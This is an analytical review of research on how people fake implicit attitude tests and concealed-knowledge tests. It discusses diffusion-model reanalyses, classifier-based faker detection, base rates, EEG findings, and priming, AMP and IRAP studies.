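The diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how people make quick choices between two responses. Evidence about the right answer builds up from moment to moment, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries. One boundary triggers the correct key press and the other triggers an error. The model's main quantities are

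- drift rate (v), the average speed at which evidence for the correct response builds up;
- boundary separation (a), the amount of evidence a person requires before responding, which reflects caution;
- non-decision time (t0), the time that everything else takes, such as reading the word and moving the finger.

A low drift rate makes people slower and less accurate. Caution makes them slower but more accurate, and a longer non-decision time makes them slower without changing their accuracy. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate part of this with experiments where harder stimuli lowered the quality of the evidence and instructions to be fast or accurate changed how much evidence people required.

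Estimating the full model takes specialist software. Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman (2007), in *An EZ-diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, offered a shortcut that needs only three numbers from a block: the proportion of correct responses (P), the mean response time (M) and the variance of the response times (V). With L = ln(P/(1 − P)), and P above one half,

v = s × [L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / V]^(1/4)

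a = s² × L / v

t0 = M − (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

The scaling constant s is 0.1 by convention. Times are in seconds, so anyone starting from milliseconds must divide the variance by a million, according to the instructions for the online calculator *The EZ-Diffusion Model*.

The honest respondent from the earlier example averaged 700 ms in the congruent block, with a standard deviation of about 290 ms. If she made errors on 5% of trials, the equations give the first row of the table. The other rows show the same block with different kinds of faking.

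| Behavior | Correct | Mean | Standard deviation | v | a | t0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 700 ms | 290 ms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 s |
| Waits exactly 300 ms before each key press | 95% | 1,000 ms | 290 ms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.60 s |
| Waits 300 ms on average, but unevenly | 95% | 1,000 ms | 417 ms | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.42 s |
| Presses the wrong key on purpose | 65% | 700 ms | 290 ms | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.34 s |

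If a test-taker delays every response by exactly 300 ms, the whole delay correctly ends up in non-decision time. But nobody can wait that evenly. If her delays vary with a standard deviation of 300 ms, the estimated drift rate falls and estimated caution rises, although she sorted the words exactly as before. Deliberate errors distort the drift rate even more. Because the model is based on the assumption that people try to press the correct key, someone who knows the answer and presses the wrong key looks like someone who can hardly tell the categories apart.

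### Whether faking leaves the drift rate alone

In 2007 Klauer and colleagues turned these quantities into three separate IAT effects by subtracting the congruent value from the incongruent one:

IATv = incongruent v − congruent v

IATa = incongruent a − congruent a

IATt0 = incongruent t0 − congruent t0

IATv is scored in the opposite direction to D. An extravert has a higher drift rate in the congruent blocks of an extraversion IAT, so her IATv is negative. On an IAT about politics, IATv was related to people's stated political views. IATa was related to scores on control IATs, which measure only the effects of the method, and IATt0 was related to neither. Klauer and colleagues suggested that faking might affect caution and non-decision time. If it affected only these, IATv would still reflect the honest association.

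Röhner and Ewers (2015), in *Trying to separate the wheat from the chaff*, tested this by reanalysing the 2013 extraversion study. They used the program fast-dm, which analyses the whole distribution of response times and uses a different scale from the EZ equations. Three people's data did not fit the model, which left 81 people. The table shows the average IATv.

| Group | Baseline | Second test | Third test |
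|---|---|---|---|
| Retest only | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| Introverted without advice, then extraverted with it | −0.41 | 0.87 | −1.30 |
| Extraverted without advice, then introverted with it | −0.42 | −1.30 | −0.12 |

Faking moved IATv in the instructed direction in all four conditions, and the change was significant in all but informed faking of introversion. For informed faking of extraversion, the change was significant compared with the group's own baseline, but the group did not differ significantly from people who just repeated the test. IATa changed only in the informed introversion condition, where it fell from −0.01 to −1.33 because people became more cautious in the congruent blocks. IATt0 did not change significantly from baseline in any condition. These results are nearly the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

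Röhner and Ewers suggest that fakers temporarily change their own associations, perhaps by telling themselves that they will be an introvert for the next few minutes. Sorting *me* with *shy* would then actually become easier. They add that those given advice on how to fake introversion have an easier task, so they can adjust how cautiously they respond instead.

Deliberate errors are a simpler explanation for the result for naive faking of introversion. The drift rate in the congruent blocks fell from 2.08 to 0.08, which would mean that these people had almost no idea which key was correct. But the 2013 analysis had found that they made errors on about a third of trials, and many of those errors were probably deliberate. Röhner and Ewers use such errors to explain why the drift rate also fell in the incongruent blocks, and they found that the model fitted this group somewhat worse.

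Naive faking of extraversion is better evidence for a change in associations. The drift rate in the congruent blocks rose from 2.22 to 2.80, and neither waiting nor pressing wrong keys would raise it. Still, 2.80 was not significantly higher than the retest group's 2.20, and trying harder in those blocks might produce the same increase.

The results also depend on the software. Röhner and Thoss (2018), in *EZ*, applied the EZ equations to the same data, leaving out two people who got exactly half of their responses right, because L and v are then zero and a becomes zero divided by zero. IATv changed in all four conditions. IATa and IATt0 changed only when faking was informed, in both directions.

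Röhner and Thoss attribute the additional findings to EZ's greater statistical power, and simulations by other researchers support this for small numbers of trials. But EZ also relies on the variance, which a few long pauses can inflate. The two analyses differ on whether informed fakers delay their key presses after deciding, so Röhner and Ewers's conclusion that faking occurs entirely within the decision is uncertain. Both indicate that IATv can't replace D as a faking-free score. An unusual IATa might be a clue that someone who received advice has faked.

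### Training a program to recognise fakers

Researchers can also detect faking with a classifier, a program that derives a rule for separating fakers from honest people using data from known examples of both. In 2018, Boldt, While and Breimer tried seven types of classifier on an IAT they had developed. According to *Lying on the Dissection Table* by Röhner and colleagues, the classifiers detected faking better than Ratio 150–10000 did, and logistic regression worked best. All the fakers had received advice, and the analysis did not distinguish faking low from faking high.

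*Lying on the Dissection Table* covers more conditions. Röhner, Thoss and Schütz combined seven data sets in which people had faked IATs and questionnaires about extraversion, conscientiousness, self-esteem or need for cognition (the enjoyment of hard thinking). They report 1,039 participants, although the seven sets add up to 1,416. The totals match if one group of 84 people and one of 293 each appear in two sets and are counted only once. So the 2011 self-esteem experiment and the 2013 extraversion experiment apparently did use the same 84 people. The overlap matters because all the results on informed faking come from those two experiments.

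The researchers compared logistic regression with two other classifiers. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For the IATs, they also compared three kinds of input:

- response patterns, meaning the time and correctness of every response;
- scores, meaning D and IATv;
- faking indices, including CTS, Ratio 150–10000, IATa, IATt0 and measures of slowing, speeding up or making errors in particular blocks.

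They trained a separate classifier for each condition, with equal numbers of fakers and honest people, and tested each one on people whose data were not used in training.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged people who really faked. Recall is the share of fakers whom the classifier flags, which is another name for the hit rate. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

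The lowest F1 was .44, for a random forest that used only scores to detect naive faking of high conscientiousness on the IAT. Its precision was .45 and its recall .44, slightly worse than chance. The highest F1 was .98, for a classifier that used scores to detect informed faking of low self-esteem on the IAT. It flagged 97% of the fakers and no honest people.

The next table gives F1 values for people who had not practiced that kind of faking, averaged over all the classifiers and inputs.

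| | Naive faking | Informed faking |
|---|---|---|
| IATs | .70 | .84 |
| Questionnaires | .82 | .78 |
| Faking low, both kinds of test | .82 | .87 |
| Faking high, both kinds of test | .68 | .76 |

The average F1 of .68 for naive faking of high scores is close to what an examiner would get by flagging everybody when half the people are fakers. Flagging everybody would give a precision of .50 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of .67. A moderately useful classifier with precision and recall both at .68 would also have an F1 of .68, so an examiner can't tell from F1 alone which of these they have.

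Naive fakers were harder to detect on IATs than on questionnaires, where people can easily find the answers that create the right impression and so change their responses more. The difficulty of faking an IAT may therefore also make attempts hard to detect. Some undetected fakers may have done little harm. Earlier studies found that people could hardly change their scores on a conscientiousness IAT, and a classifier that uses only scores can't separate fakers from honest people if their scores are the same.

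People who faked IATs were easier to detect when they had been given advice on how to fake, probably because they all did much the same thing. Röhner and colleagues call it good news that manuals on how to beat tests might help examiners catch the people who read them. That would hold only if the manual's writer didn't know about the classifier, since one who did could advise readers to slow down less or to answer some trials without faking.

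Practice in faking made little difference to detection. The choice of algorithm also mattered little on IATs, where the average F1 was .77 for logistic regression, .75 for random forests and .73 for XGBoost.

### What the classifiers used

Faking indices were the best input for IATs, with an average F1 of .79, compared with .76 for response patterns and .71 for scores. The researchers concluded that indices outperform response patterns, but the difference could be due to chance (d = 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.54). The comparison also favored the indices, because the researchers chose a different set of them for each direction of faking, and for extraversion and self-esteem also according to whether the fakers had advice, which an examiner may not know. They had also derived some of these indices from the 2013 extraversion data, one of the seven datasets. Several indices require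 an honest baseline.

IATa was the most informative index overall and the most important one for naive faking of low scores on all four IATs. This is surprising, because the two earlier reanalyses had found no effect of naive faking on IATa. Larger samples may have revealed a smaller effect. An index can also help a logistic regression in combination with other indices even when the group averages barely differ.

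Still, no single cut-off on IATa can separate fakers from honest people. As expected, people faking low extraversion had lower values than honest people, and people faking high extraversion usually had higher ones. But on the self-esteem IAT, naive fakers had lower values whether they were faking low or high self-esteem. Röhner and colleagues also warn that IATa is not a pure measure of faking, because it reflects how difficult a person finds the task.

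The EZ equations can also give an impossible, negative non-decision time. If the respondent averaged 1,000 ms with 95% correct responses but a standard deviation of 750 ms, hers would be about −0.04 seconds. The researchers excluded 68 cases with negative times, 52 of them fakers, and interpret this as a strong effect of faking on response times. But if two thirds of the participants were fakers, as in a design with three equal groups, about 45 of the 68 would be fakers by chance. The excess is small, although the exclusions may have removed some of the people whose faking most distorted their response times.

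The near-perfect result for self-esteem depends on the attribute being measured as well as the classifier. Honest people averaged 0.70 on the self-esteem IAT at baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If scores followed a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 100 honest people would score below zero. A classifier can therefore catch people who fake very low self-esteem just by flagging negative scores, but it would also flag anyone whose honest score was that low. The method would be much less useful for extraversion, where many honest people score below zero.

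### When few people fake

An equal mix of fakers and honest people is convenient for training, but it makes precision higher than it would be in most real assessments. If a classifier flags 75% of fakers and 25% of honest people, then in a sample with 500 of each it flags 375 fakers and 125 honest people, so its precision is .75. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants fake, the same classifier flags 75 of them and 225 of the 900 honest applicants. Only 75 of the 300 flagged people are fakers, so precision falls to .25 and F1 falls from .75 to about .38.

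For even half of the accusations to be correct at this rate of faking, the examiner would have to reduce false alarms from 25% to about 8% without missing any more fakers. The classifier might still be useful for decisions with milder consequences. Among the 700 people it does not flag, only 25 (3.6%) are fakers, compared with 10% of the whole group. An employer could reasonably ask the other 300 to take a different test, but rejecting them would be unfair because most of them did not fake.

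This problem could affect the best classifier too. It raised no false alarms among the 28 honest people in its comparison group, but a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of honest people would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 28. With that false-alarm rate and a recall of .97, it would flag 97 fakers and 90 honest people among the 1,000 applicants, so nearly half of the accusations would be wrong.

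All the fakers in these data sets were following instructions. Röhner and colleagues point out that applicants might use more varied strategies than students in a laboratory, or less varied ones if they had all read the same manual. Training a classifier on real applicants would require knowing which of them had faked. In a 2020 study of a personality questionnaire, Calanna and colleagues used mostly real assessments and labeled people as fakers using a lie scale, a set of questions meant to detect people who present themselves too favorably. A classifier trained on such labels can at best reproduce them, including the mistaken ones.

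### Brain activity during a faked test

Recording brain activity might reveal faking before it affects the key press. Schindler and colleagues looked for such a signal using EEG with 128 electrodes. They recruited 24 people and analysed 20, after excluding two for medical reasons and two because of poor recordings. After a practice test, each student took a brief IAT on doping three times, once honestly, once faking approval and once faking opposition, in varying order. To fake, they slowed down in one block of the test.

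The researchers averaged the electrical response to the pictures over about 32 usable trials per block. They compared the block in which a person was slowing down with the other block of the same test. The responses did not differ in the first 130 ms after a picture appeared. Between 150 and 200 ms, the signal was less negative at the back of the head and less positive at the front when people were faking. From 300 to 700 ms, it was less positive over the center and top of the head. This later period includes the P300, a brain wave also used in tests for concealed knowledge. The two honest blocks did not differ in any period.

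Schindler and colleagues also estimated which brain areas produced the early difference. One was the right inferior frontal gyrus, which other studies have linked to holding back automatic responses. This suggests that fakers were suppressing a response they had already begun to prepare. The evidence for the location is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, because the researchers used a lenient threshold to identify areas (p < .005, without correction for the many locations tested).

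These are averages over 20 people, and the researchers did not try to classify individuals. Most differences between blocks were about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, while faking moved the D scores by more than two standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, at least four in five fakers should show the pattern for the most reliable EEG differences (p < .001). But about half of honest people would show it too, because their two blocks also differ by chance. In this sample, the ordinary test score would have been the better guide to who was faking.

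The signal might also come from something other than faking. The students knew before each block whether they would have to slow down, so they could prepare, and the experiment had no condition in which people slowed down for another reason. Schindler and colleagues argue that slowing alone would mostly affect the P300 and would not explain the earlier differences. They also note that one early difference, between 200 and 300 ms, appeared only when students faked approval, which was further from their honest attitude. That fits a conflict between the honest response and the faked one. In a better test, people would delay their key presses in one block without trying to create any impression, and researchers would check whether the early differences disappeared.

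## Faking priming, misattribution and relational tasks

The IAT is convenient for fakers because all the trials they need to slow down on appear in the same blocks. Other indirect measures mix these trials with the rest, allow less time to respond, or don't measure speed. If resistance to faking depends on such details, an examiner could choose a task that is harder to fake.

### Evaluative priming

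Each trial of an evaluative priming task begins with a picture, called the prime, which the person is supposed to ignore. A word follows, and she presses one key if it is good and another if it is bad. People tend to respond faster when they feel the same way about the picture and the word. In the version that Bar-Anan, in *Strategic Modification of the Evaluative Priming Effect Does Not Reduce Its Sensitivity*, used with pictures of politicians or of Black and White people, the picture appears for 275 ms. The word then replaces it and stays until the person responds or 800 ms have passed. The score is

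priming effect = mean time on mismatched trials − mean time on matched trials

As with "congruent" blocks in an IAT, researchers decide which pairs count as matched from the preference they expect.

The effect averages only 9 to 12 ms in Bar-Anan's standard versions, and a faker could cancel it by delaying her matched responses by about a hundredth of a second. But matched and mismatched trials are mixed together, so she would have to recognise the picture, read the word, work out which kind of trial it is and then wait, all in about a second.

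Psychologists relied on this lack of time. In a review of the research, Fazio describes priming effects that appear when the word starts 300 ms after the picture but not when it starts 1,000 ms after. This suggested that the effect comes from a fast reaction, which people have no time to interfere with when the interval is short.

In *Controllability and resource dependence in automatic evaluation*, Klauer and Teige-Mocigemba (2007) tested whether people could control priming with an interval of 275 ms and considerable time pressure. People could still eliminate the effect, and even partly reverse it. In *'Automatic' evaluation?* (2008), the same researchers used pictures of Arabs and popular celebrities. Good words followed Arab faces more often than bad words did, and German participants who knew this showed no priming effect for those faces. Other pictures still produced priming, so these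 participants had not just stopped looking at the pictures.

In a second experiment, participants also counteracted the effect when they tried to respond especially fast and accurately to mismatched words, either for a payoff or to fake the result. The researchers suggest that people had formed if-then plans, such as "if I see an Arab face, I will get ready to press *good*". Such a plan spares the faker most of the work described above, because she can prepare the right key when she sees the picture instead of classifying the trial after the word appears.

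### Do response deadlines prevent faking?

*On the (un)controllability of affective priming* (Degner, 2009) reports three experiments. In the first two, people could reduce, eliminate or enlarge the priming effect when instructed to. Showing the picture more briefly and shortening the interval only partly prevented this. The third experiment added a response deadline of about 600 ms, and attempts to fake failed. The deadline looked like a defence that any examiner could easily add.

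Teige-Mocigemba and Klauer retested the deadline in two experiments in 2013 and reached a different conclusion. People could fake the task under the same 600 ms deadline as long as the faking instructions did not conflict with the pressure to be fast. A deadline stops people from faking by slowing down on matched trials, because slow responses come too late. It does much less to stop people who prepare for mismatched words, since they are already trying to be fast.

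A deadline may therefore still stop people who only think of slowing down, which is what most successful fakers do on the IAT, but it can't stop someone who knows the better strategy. Degner's result doesn't show that people can't control the priming effect.

### Does a faked priming score still reflect the attitude?

Bar-Anan asked whether people who reverse the priming effect also erase the information about their attitude. He analysed data from 1,077 volunteers on the Project Implicit website in five studies. Before the critical task, he truthfully told them that one kind of picture was more likely to come before good words and the other before bad words. This pairing ran against the preference most of them were expected to have. The studies test a strategy that a faker could use rather than faking itself, because he did not ask anyone to hide anything.

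Knowing the pattern greatly changed the priming effect. In one of the studies on race, the average effect was 12 ms in the standard task and −52 ms when people knew the pattern. In one of the studies on politics, it went from 9 to −10 ms. When people did the unbalanced task without knowing the pattern, the priming effect was close to zero.

But the reversed scores were still related to people's attitudes. In the two studies on politics, they correlated .46 and .27 with people's stated preferences, compared with .31 to .42 for the versions without the information. Bar-Anan concludes that the strategy pushed the scores in the other direction without removing the influence of the unintended reaction.

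Teige-Mocigemba and Klauer found the opposite in their second 2013 experiment, with supporters of Germany's Greens and conservative CDU. When people faked, the correlation between their priming scores and their honest questionnaire answers reversed.

The two results are compatible if participants all faked in the same direction in one study and in opposite directions in the other. Suppose a Democrat has a priming effect of +10 ms and a Republican has one of −10 ms. Bar-Anan gave everyone the same instruction. If this lowers both scores by 20 ms, they become −10 and −30 ms, and the Democrat still has the higher score. In the German experiment, people apparently faked the opposite of their own preference, which would change the scores to −10 and +10 ms and reverse their order.

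Teige-Mocigemba and Klauer also reanalysed Bar-Anan's data and found that the correlations mostly reflected which side a person was on. Among people on the same side, the size of the effect was much less closely related to their attitude. So if all applicants for a job try to give the same impression, their faked priming scores might still show roughly which side each applicant favors, but not much about how strongly they favor it.

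### The Affect Misattribution Procedure

The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) also begins with a picture, but it doesn't use response times. Hazlett and Berinsky (2018) put the standard version online in *Stress-testing the affect misattribution procedure*. A pleasant or unpleasant picture appears for 75 ms, followed by a blank interval of 125 ms, a Chinese character for 200 ms, and then a pattern of visual noise. The person presses one key if she finds the character pleasant and another if unpleasant. The score is the percentage of characters she calls pleasant after pleasant pictures, minus the percentage after unpleasant ones.

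The idea behind the test is that people mistake their feeling about the picture for a feeling about the character. If they can't tell the two apart, they can't correct for the picture's influence. But a faker doesn't need to tell them apart, because she can ignore the character and press whichever key gives the impression she wants of her attitude to the picture.

In 2016 Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues reported two experiments in which people did fake the AMP. In one, participants had to appear to like Arabs and dislike celebrities. The effect reversed for the pictures they were faking and stayed intact for the others. They managed this without advice or earlier experience with the task. In the other experiment, with 100 supporters of the Greens or the CDU, faking removed the correlation between the AMP and people's stated political attitudes.

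*Fake it 'til you make it!*, a German student poster by Dalski, Knitter and colleagues, describes a similar result with 59 people. Those who faked their party preference changed their responses to party pictures but not to pictures of brands. An examiner therefore can't expect to catch fakers by checking whether they respond oddly to neutral pictures.

Hazlett and Berinsky asked people to resist the influence of the pictures, without asking them to create a false impression. They analysed data from 1,144 participants recruited online. Some received the ordinary instructions, some also received a warning about the pictures, and the rest were offered a bonus of 10 cents to $1, on top of the basic pay of 40 cents, for rating the characters "honestly".

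| Condition | People | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 182 | 35 points |
| Warning | 189 | 31 points |
| Warning and bonus | 773 | 22 points |

The bonus reliably reduced the effect, but the warning alone did not. The size of the bonus made no difference. The averages combine two groups of people, one with effects of around 50 points and another with effects near zero. The bonus moved people from the first group to the second rather than weakening the effect for everyone. If everybody's true effect were either 50 or zero, the averages would mean that about 30% of people avoided the influence under ordinary instructions and about 56% when they could earn a bonus.

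People who said they had tried hard to resist the pictures were more often in the group near zero. People offered a bonus took about 200 ms longer to respond than people given ordinary instructions, who averaged 862 ms. A deadline might therefore make it harder to resist the pictures, but it would probably do little to stop someone from answering according to them.

The experiment may understate how well people can control their responses, because it used pictures that nearly everybody likes or nearly everybody dislikes, and participants had no reason to conceal their reactions apart from a small payment. Eder and Deutsch (2015), in *Watch the target!*, used a different incentive. They led people to believe that each meaningless target was a real word with a correct answer, and told them when they were supposedly wrong. This also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

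### Do people notice the picture's influence?

The case for the AMP as an unintentional measure depends partly on whether people know the pictures are affecting their answers. In the four studies reported in *Reporting Intentional Rating of the Primes Predicts Priming Effects*, Bar-Anan and Nosek found that the test's validity rested mostly on people who said they had deliberately rated the pictures. If these reports are accurate, much of the AMP works like a roundabout questionnaire.

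In *Effects on the Affect Misattribution Procedure are strongly moderated by influence awareness*, Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023) asked people on each trial whether the picture had influenced their answer. The effect was much larger on trials where they said it had. A small 2026 study, *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, also found a large difference among 27 people who saw pictures for 75 ms. When they reported an influence, they called 92% of targets pleasant after positive pictures and 4.5% after negative ones. When they reported none, the figures were 79% and 77%.

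A serious objection to reading these results as evidence that awareness causes the effect is that people may infer the influence from their own answers. Someone who answers "pleasant" after seeing a puppy may infer that the puppy influenced her, whereas if she answers "unpleasant" she would infer that it didn't. Other researchers tested this explanation in seven experiments with 2,350 participants. The same pattern appeared when people judged whether a picture had influenced someone else, and when the picture was shown only after the answer, too late to influence it. The reports also depended on how the researchers asked. On trials where the answer matched the picture, people reported an influence 43% of the time when they had to press a key to report it, and accepted that there had been one 65% of the time when they had to press a key to deny it.

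So it remains uncertain how often people notice the influence as it happens. But anyone who can see whether the picture shows an Arab or a celebrity has enough information to choose a key when faking, even if she never notices how the pictures affect her honest answers.

The wording of the answers also matters. In three experiments reported in *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited*, slight changes to the response options cancelled or reversed the effect. The proposed explanation is that people simplify the task to "Is it pleasant, yes or no?" and take the answer from the picture. If so, the score depends on how people turn the picture into an answer, and a faker only has to turn the picture into a different answer.

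### The Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure

The IAT shows which categories a person associates but not how she relates them. Associating oneself with *good* could mean "I am good" or "I want to be good". The Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure (IRAP) is designed to separate such beliefs by measuring how fast people confirm or deny particular statements.

In an IRAP on disgust, the screen shows a phrase such as "I think it is disgusting" at the top, a picture of rotten meat below it, and *True* and *False* at the bottom. In one block, people must answer as if disgusting things are disgusting, so the correct answer is *True*. In the next block, they must answer as if disgusting things are pleasant, so the correct answer is *False*. As in many IATs, they have to correct a wrong answer before going on. The phrases can be positive or negative and the pictures pleasant or disgusting,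 which gives four kinds of trial. Researchers usually compute a separate D score for each kind from the difference in speed between the two rules.

To reverse her score, a faker has to respond slowly under the rule she agrees with and quickly under the other, while still following whichever rule applies. To pass the practice blocks, people must answer at least 80% of trials correctly, with a median response time under 2 seconds.

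The first faking study suggested that this was too much to manage. McKenna, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the Fake-ability of the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure (IRAP)*, divided 36 students into three groups of 12. One group just repeated the test, another tried to appear to like unpleasant words and dislike pleasant ones, and the third tried to do the same after being told which responses to slow down and which to speed up. None of the groups showed signs of faking. But comparing two groups of 12 gives only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.8 standard deviations. The third group also received conflicting instructions, to respond slowly on some trials and rapidly on every trial.

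In *Faking Revisited* (2016), Hughes, Hussey and colleagues tested faking again in four experiments. Every participant first took the IRAP honestly, then received instructions and took it again. The table shows a typical change for each group of fakers. The participant counts in the first two rows include controls who did not fake.

| Topic | What the fakers received | People | Change in D when faking |
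|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad words | a goal only | 52 | no reliable difference from controls |
| Disgust | a goal and a hint to work out how the task works | 47 | disgusting pictures with negative phrases: −0.64 to −0.10 |
| Race | the same hint | 20 | White faces with positive words: 0.32 to 0.10 |
| Race | when to respond slowly or quickly, with reminders | 23 | White faces with positive words: 0.35 to −0.98 |

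The failure in the first experiment is not conclusive. When bad words appeared with positive adjectives, the fakers' scores moved 0.36 in the instructed direction and the controls' moved 0.13. With roughly 26 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance or to real but modest success at faking.

Hughes and colleagues conclude from the next two experiments that a hint lets people eliminate their effects but not reverse them. The disgust experiment supports this for the group average, but individual scores became much more varied. For disgusting pictures with negative phrases, the standard deviation rose from 0.33 to 0.71. If half the fakers had stayed at −0.64 and the other half had reversed their scores to +0.44, the average would be −0.10, as observed, and the standard deviation would be about 0.63. So some people may well have learned to reverse the effect while others didn't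 change their scores at all.

The evidence from the race experiment is weaker. After the hint, only one of the four scores changed, by 0.22 (p = .05). No group repeated the test honestly, and in the first experiment an equivalent score among the controls had fallen by 0.24 without any faking. Repetition alone could therefore explain the change.

Nothing like that can explain the results of people given a full strategy. All four of their scores moved in the instructed direction, by 0.97 to 1.33. A message before each block told them whether to respond quickly or slowly, so they didn't have to remember the strategy while following the rule.

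Asking people to imagine being somebody else is not enough to change their scores. In *Faking a race IRAP effect*, Dunne, McEnteggart and colleagues (2018) asked 44 white Irish students to retake the test while imagining that they were a Black person in a mainly white country. None of the four scores changed significantly. Welsh and English people shifted their IAT scores when they responded as the other nationality, but answering as someone else is not quite the same as imagining being them.

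### Changing one kind of trial

In the fourth experiment by Hughes and colleagues, heterosexual men tried to respond as homosexual men would, and homosexual men tried to respond as heterosexual men would. The test paired pictures of naked men and women with words for attractive and unattractive. The researchers wanted participants to reverse one score, reduce another and leave the other two unchanged, because this would be harder to notice than reversing all four.

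The strategy for a heterosexual man was to respond slowly to pictures of women with *attractive* words under both rules. As on the IAT, slowing down equally only pulls the score towards zero. For pictures of men with *attractive* words, he had to respond slowly under the rule that men are unattractive and quickly under the rule that they are attractive, which reverses the gap in speed between the rules.

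Scores from 31 men were usable. The score they were supposed to reverse changed by 0.88 among heterosexual men and 1.21 among homosexual men, and the score they were supposed to reduce fell by 0.36 and 0.25 respectively. But the two scores that should have stayed the same also changed, by between 0.29 and 0.41. People can evidently target one kind of trial, but not very precisely.

### Pushing and pulling

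The approach-avoidance task measures attitudes through movement. People push or pull a joystick in response to pictures, and someone afraid of spiders should push pictures of spiders away faster than she pulls them closer. To hide her fear, she has to slow down when pushing or speed up when pulling.

Hughes and colleagues include the joystick task among those that people can fake, citing Langner and colleagues' (2010) experiment on fear of spiders. Participants tried to fake both high and low fear. They succeeded in only one direction on the joystick task, but in both directions on the questionnaires and on a test of their behavior. However, the joystick task was less useful for catching fakers than the other measures, and did about as well only when the examiner cared more about not accusing honest people than about finding fakers.

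### What makes a task hard to fake

| Task | What the faker must know | Time to act | Is slowing one kind of trial enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | which combined task to do slowly | up to 10 s per trial | yes |
| Evaluative priming | which key to prepare after each picture | 275 ms before the word, then often under 1 s | only without a strict deadline |
| AMP | which impression to give | usually no deadline | no, because speed doesn't count |
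| IRAP | which rule or kind of trial to answer slowly | median under 2 s | yes, if errors stay low |

Whether people can fake a test seems to depend more on knowing how it works than on how much time they have. Röhner and colleagues point out that faking a questionnaire requires understanding the questions, whereas faking an IAT requires understanding how the test measures attitudes. By this standard, the AMP is closer to a questionnaire because the answer itself makes up the score. Although its time intervals are very short, people reversed their scores on their first attempt without advice. The IRAP allows more time per trial than priming does, yet people who had just completed one still failed to fake it when they were told what result to produce but not how.

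Hughes and colleagues suggest that the IRAP may be harder to control than the IAT or the AMP, but they note that nobody had directly compared indirect measures. Their experiments changed the topic, answer options and instructions at the same time, so even the comparison between participants given only a goal and participants given a hint is rough.

The IRAP's difficulty also causes problems for honest participants. In the four experiments, the researchers excluded between 12% and 24% of participants for failing the speed and accuracy requirements on at least one of the two tests. These exclusions may also have removed people who tried to fake and couldn't keep up. The remaining honest scores were often unreliable, with split-half correlations for single kinds of trial ranging from .04 to .79. At the lower end of that range, researchers can learn almost nothing about a person from an honest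 score, so a faker has little to hide.

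## Faking tests for concealed knowledge

Researchers can measure how far faking moves a score on an attitude test, but they have no independent way to check whether the honest score was right. Tests for concealed knowledge are about events, such as whether somebody took a CD from an office. An experimenter who arranged the theft knows who is guilty, so she can count how many guilty people the test detects when they cooperate and how many when they fake.

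*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* used a staged theft, called a mock crime. Each participant chose one of two sealed envelopes, which determined whether they would be guilty or innocent, and only the experiment's coordinator knew who had which role. The guilty participants put on a black cap and latex gloves, took a key from a lecturer's jacket, let themselves into the lecturer's office and copied exam questions from a laptop. The innocent participants did none of this and learned none of the details. However, a mock crime can't reproduce the fear of conviction, because participants who steal on instructions have little at stake.

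### Pairing a confession with the truth

The autobiographical IAT replaces the usual words with sentences. *How to Accurately Detect Autobiographical Events* (Sartori, Agosta and colleagues, 2008) introduced it with six experiments, one of which used a mock theft. In one combined task, "I stole the exam" shared a key with sentences that were plainly true for everyone, such as "I'm in front of the computer". "I did not steal the exam" shared the other key with false sentences, such as "I'm climbing a mountain". The second combined task swapped the confession and the denial.

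A guilty person should respond faster when confessions share a response key with true statements, and an innocent person should respond faster when denials do. The guilty students had an average D score of 0.78 and the innocent ones −0.85, where positive values indicate guilt. The test correctly classified all 15 guilty students and 13 of the 15 innocent ones. Across the six experiments, it correctly classified 140 of 153 people, or 91%, and Sartori and colleagues concluded that it outperformed the available lie-detection techniques.

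They also thought the test could withstand faking. In one experiment, it correctly classified 22 of 25 drink-drivers who believed that getting their licences back depended on the result. The article argued that people in that position would be extremely prone to faking. Two years later, Agosta and colleagues, including Sartori, used the same drivers as an example of people with *no* reason to fake, because their offence was already beyond dispute. The second interpretation is more convincing because a hospital had measured the drivers' blood alcohol, so the experiment provides little evidence about faking.

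The 91% also needs qualification. Agosta and Sartori's 2013 review reported 92% accuracy over 412 first tests. They left out experiments that used negative sentences, such as "I did not steal the exam", because they had since found that such sentences reduce accuracy by about 30%. That rule excludes three of the original six experiments, including the mock theft and the drivers. But those three had classified 85 of 94 people correctly, so negative sentences can't always reduce accuracy that much. Most of the review's data came from the laboratory that developed the test. In a mock crime that Hu and Rosenfeld ran elsewhere, the test classified only 26 of 36 people correctly (72%).

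### A single sheet of advice

Verschuere, Prati and De Houwer (2009), in *Cheating the Lie Detector*, repeated the mock theft with students in Ghent. In the basic procedure, guilty students stole the CD and took the autobiographical IAT honestly. They then read a single sheet with an explanation of how the test works and instructions to slow down when the confession shared a key with true sentences. After reading it, they took the test again.

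The table shows how many guilty students got an innocent result in the three experiments, with the average D in brackets.

| Guilty group | Honest test | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 33% (0.30) | 78% (−0.41) |
| Experiment 2, earlier autobiographical IAT | 16% (0.41) | 74% (−0.43) |
| Experiment 2, earlier flower–insect IAT only | – | 39% (0.06) |
| Experiment 3, no deadline | 24% (0.29) | 58% (−0.12) |
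| Experiment 3, 1,200 ms deadline | 14% (0.22) | 62% (−0.09) |

The last column includes people who would have passed anyway. In the first experiment, a third of the guilty students got an innocent result before they knew how to fake, so the advice raised that share by 45 percentage points. The students slowed down in the task where the sheet told them to, but did not reliably speed up in the other.

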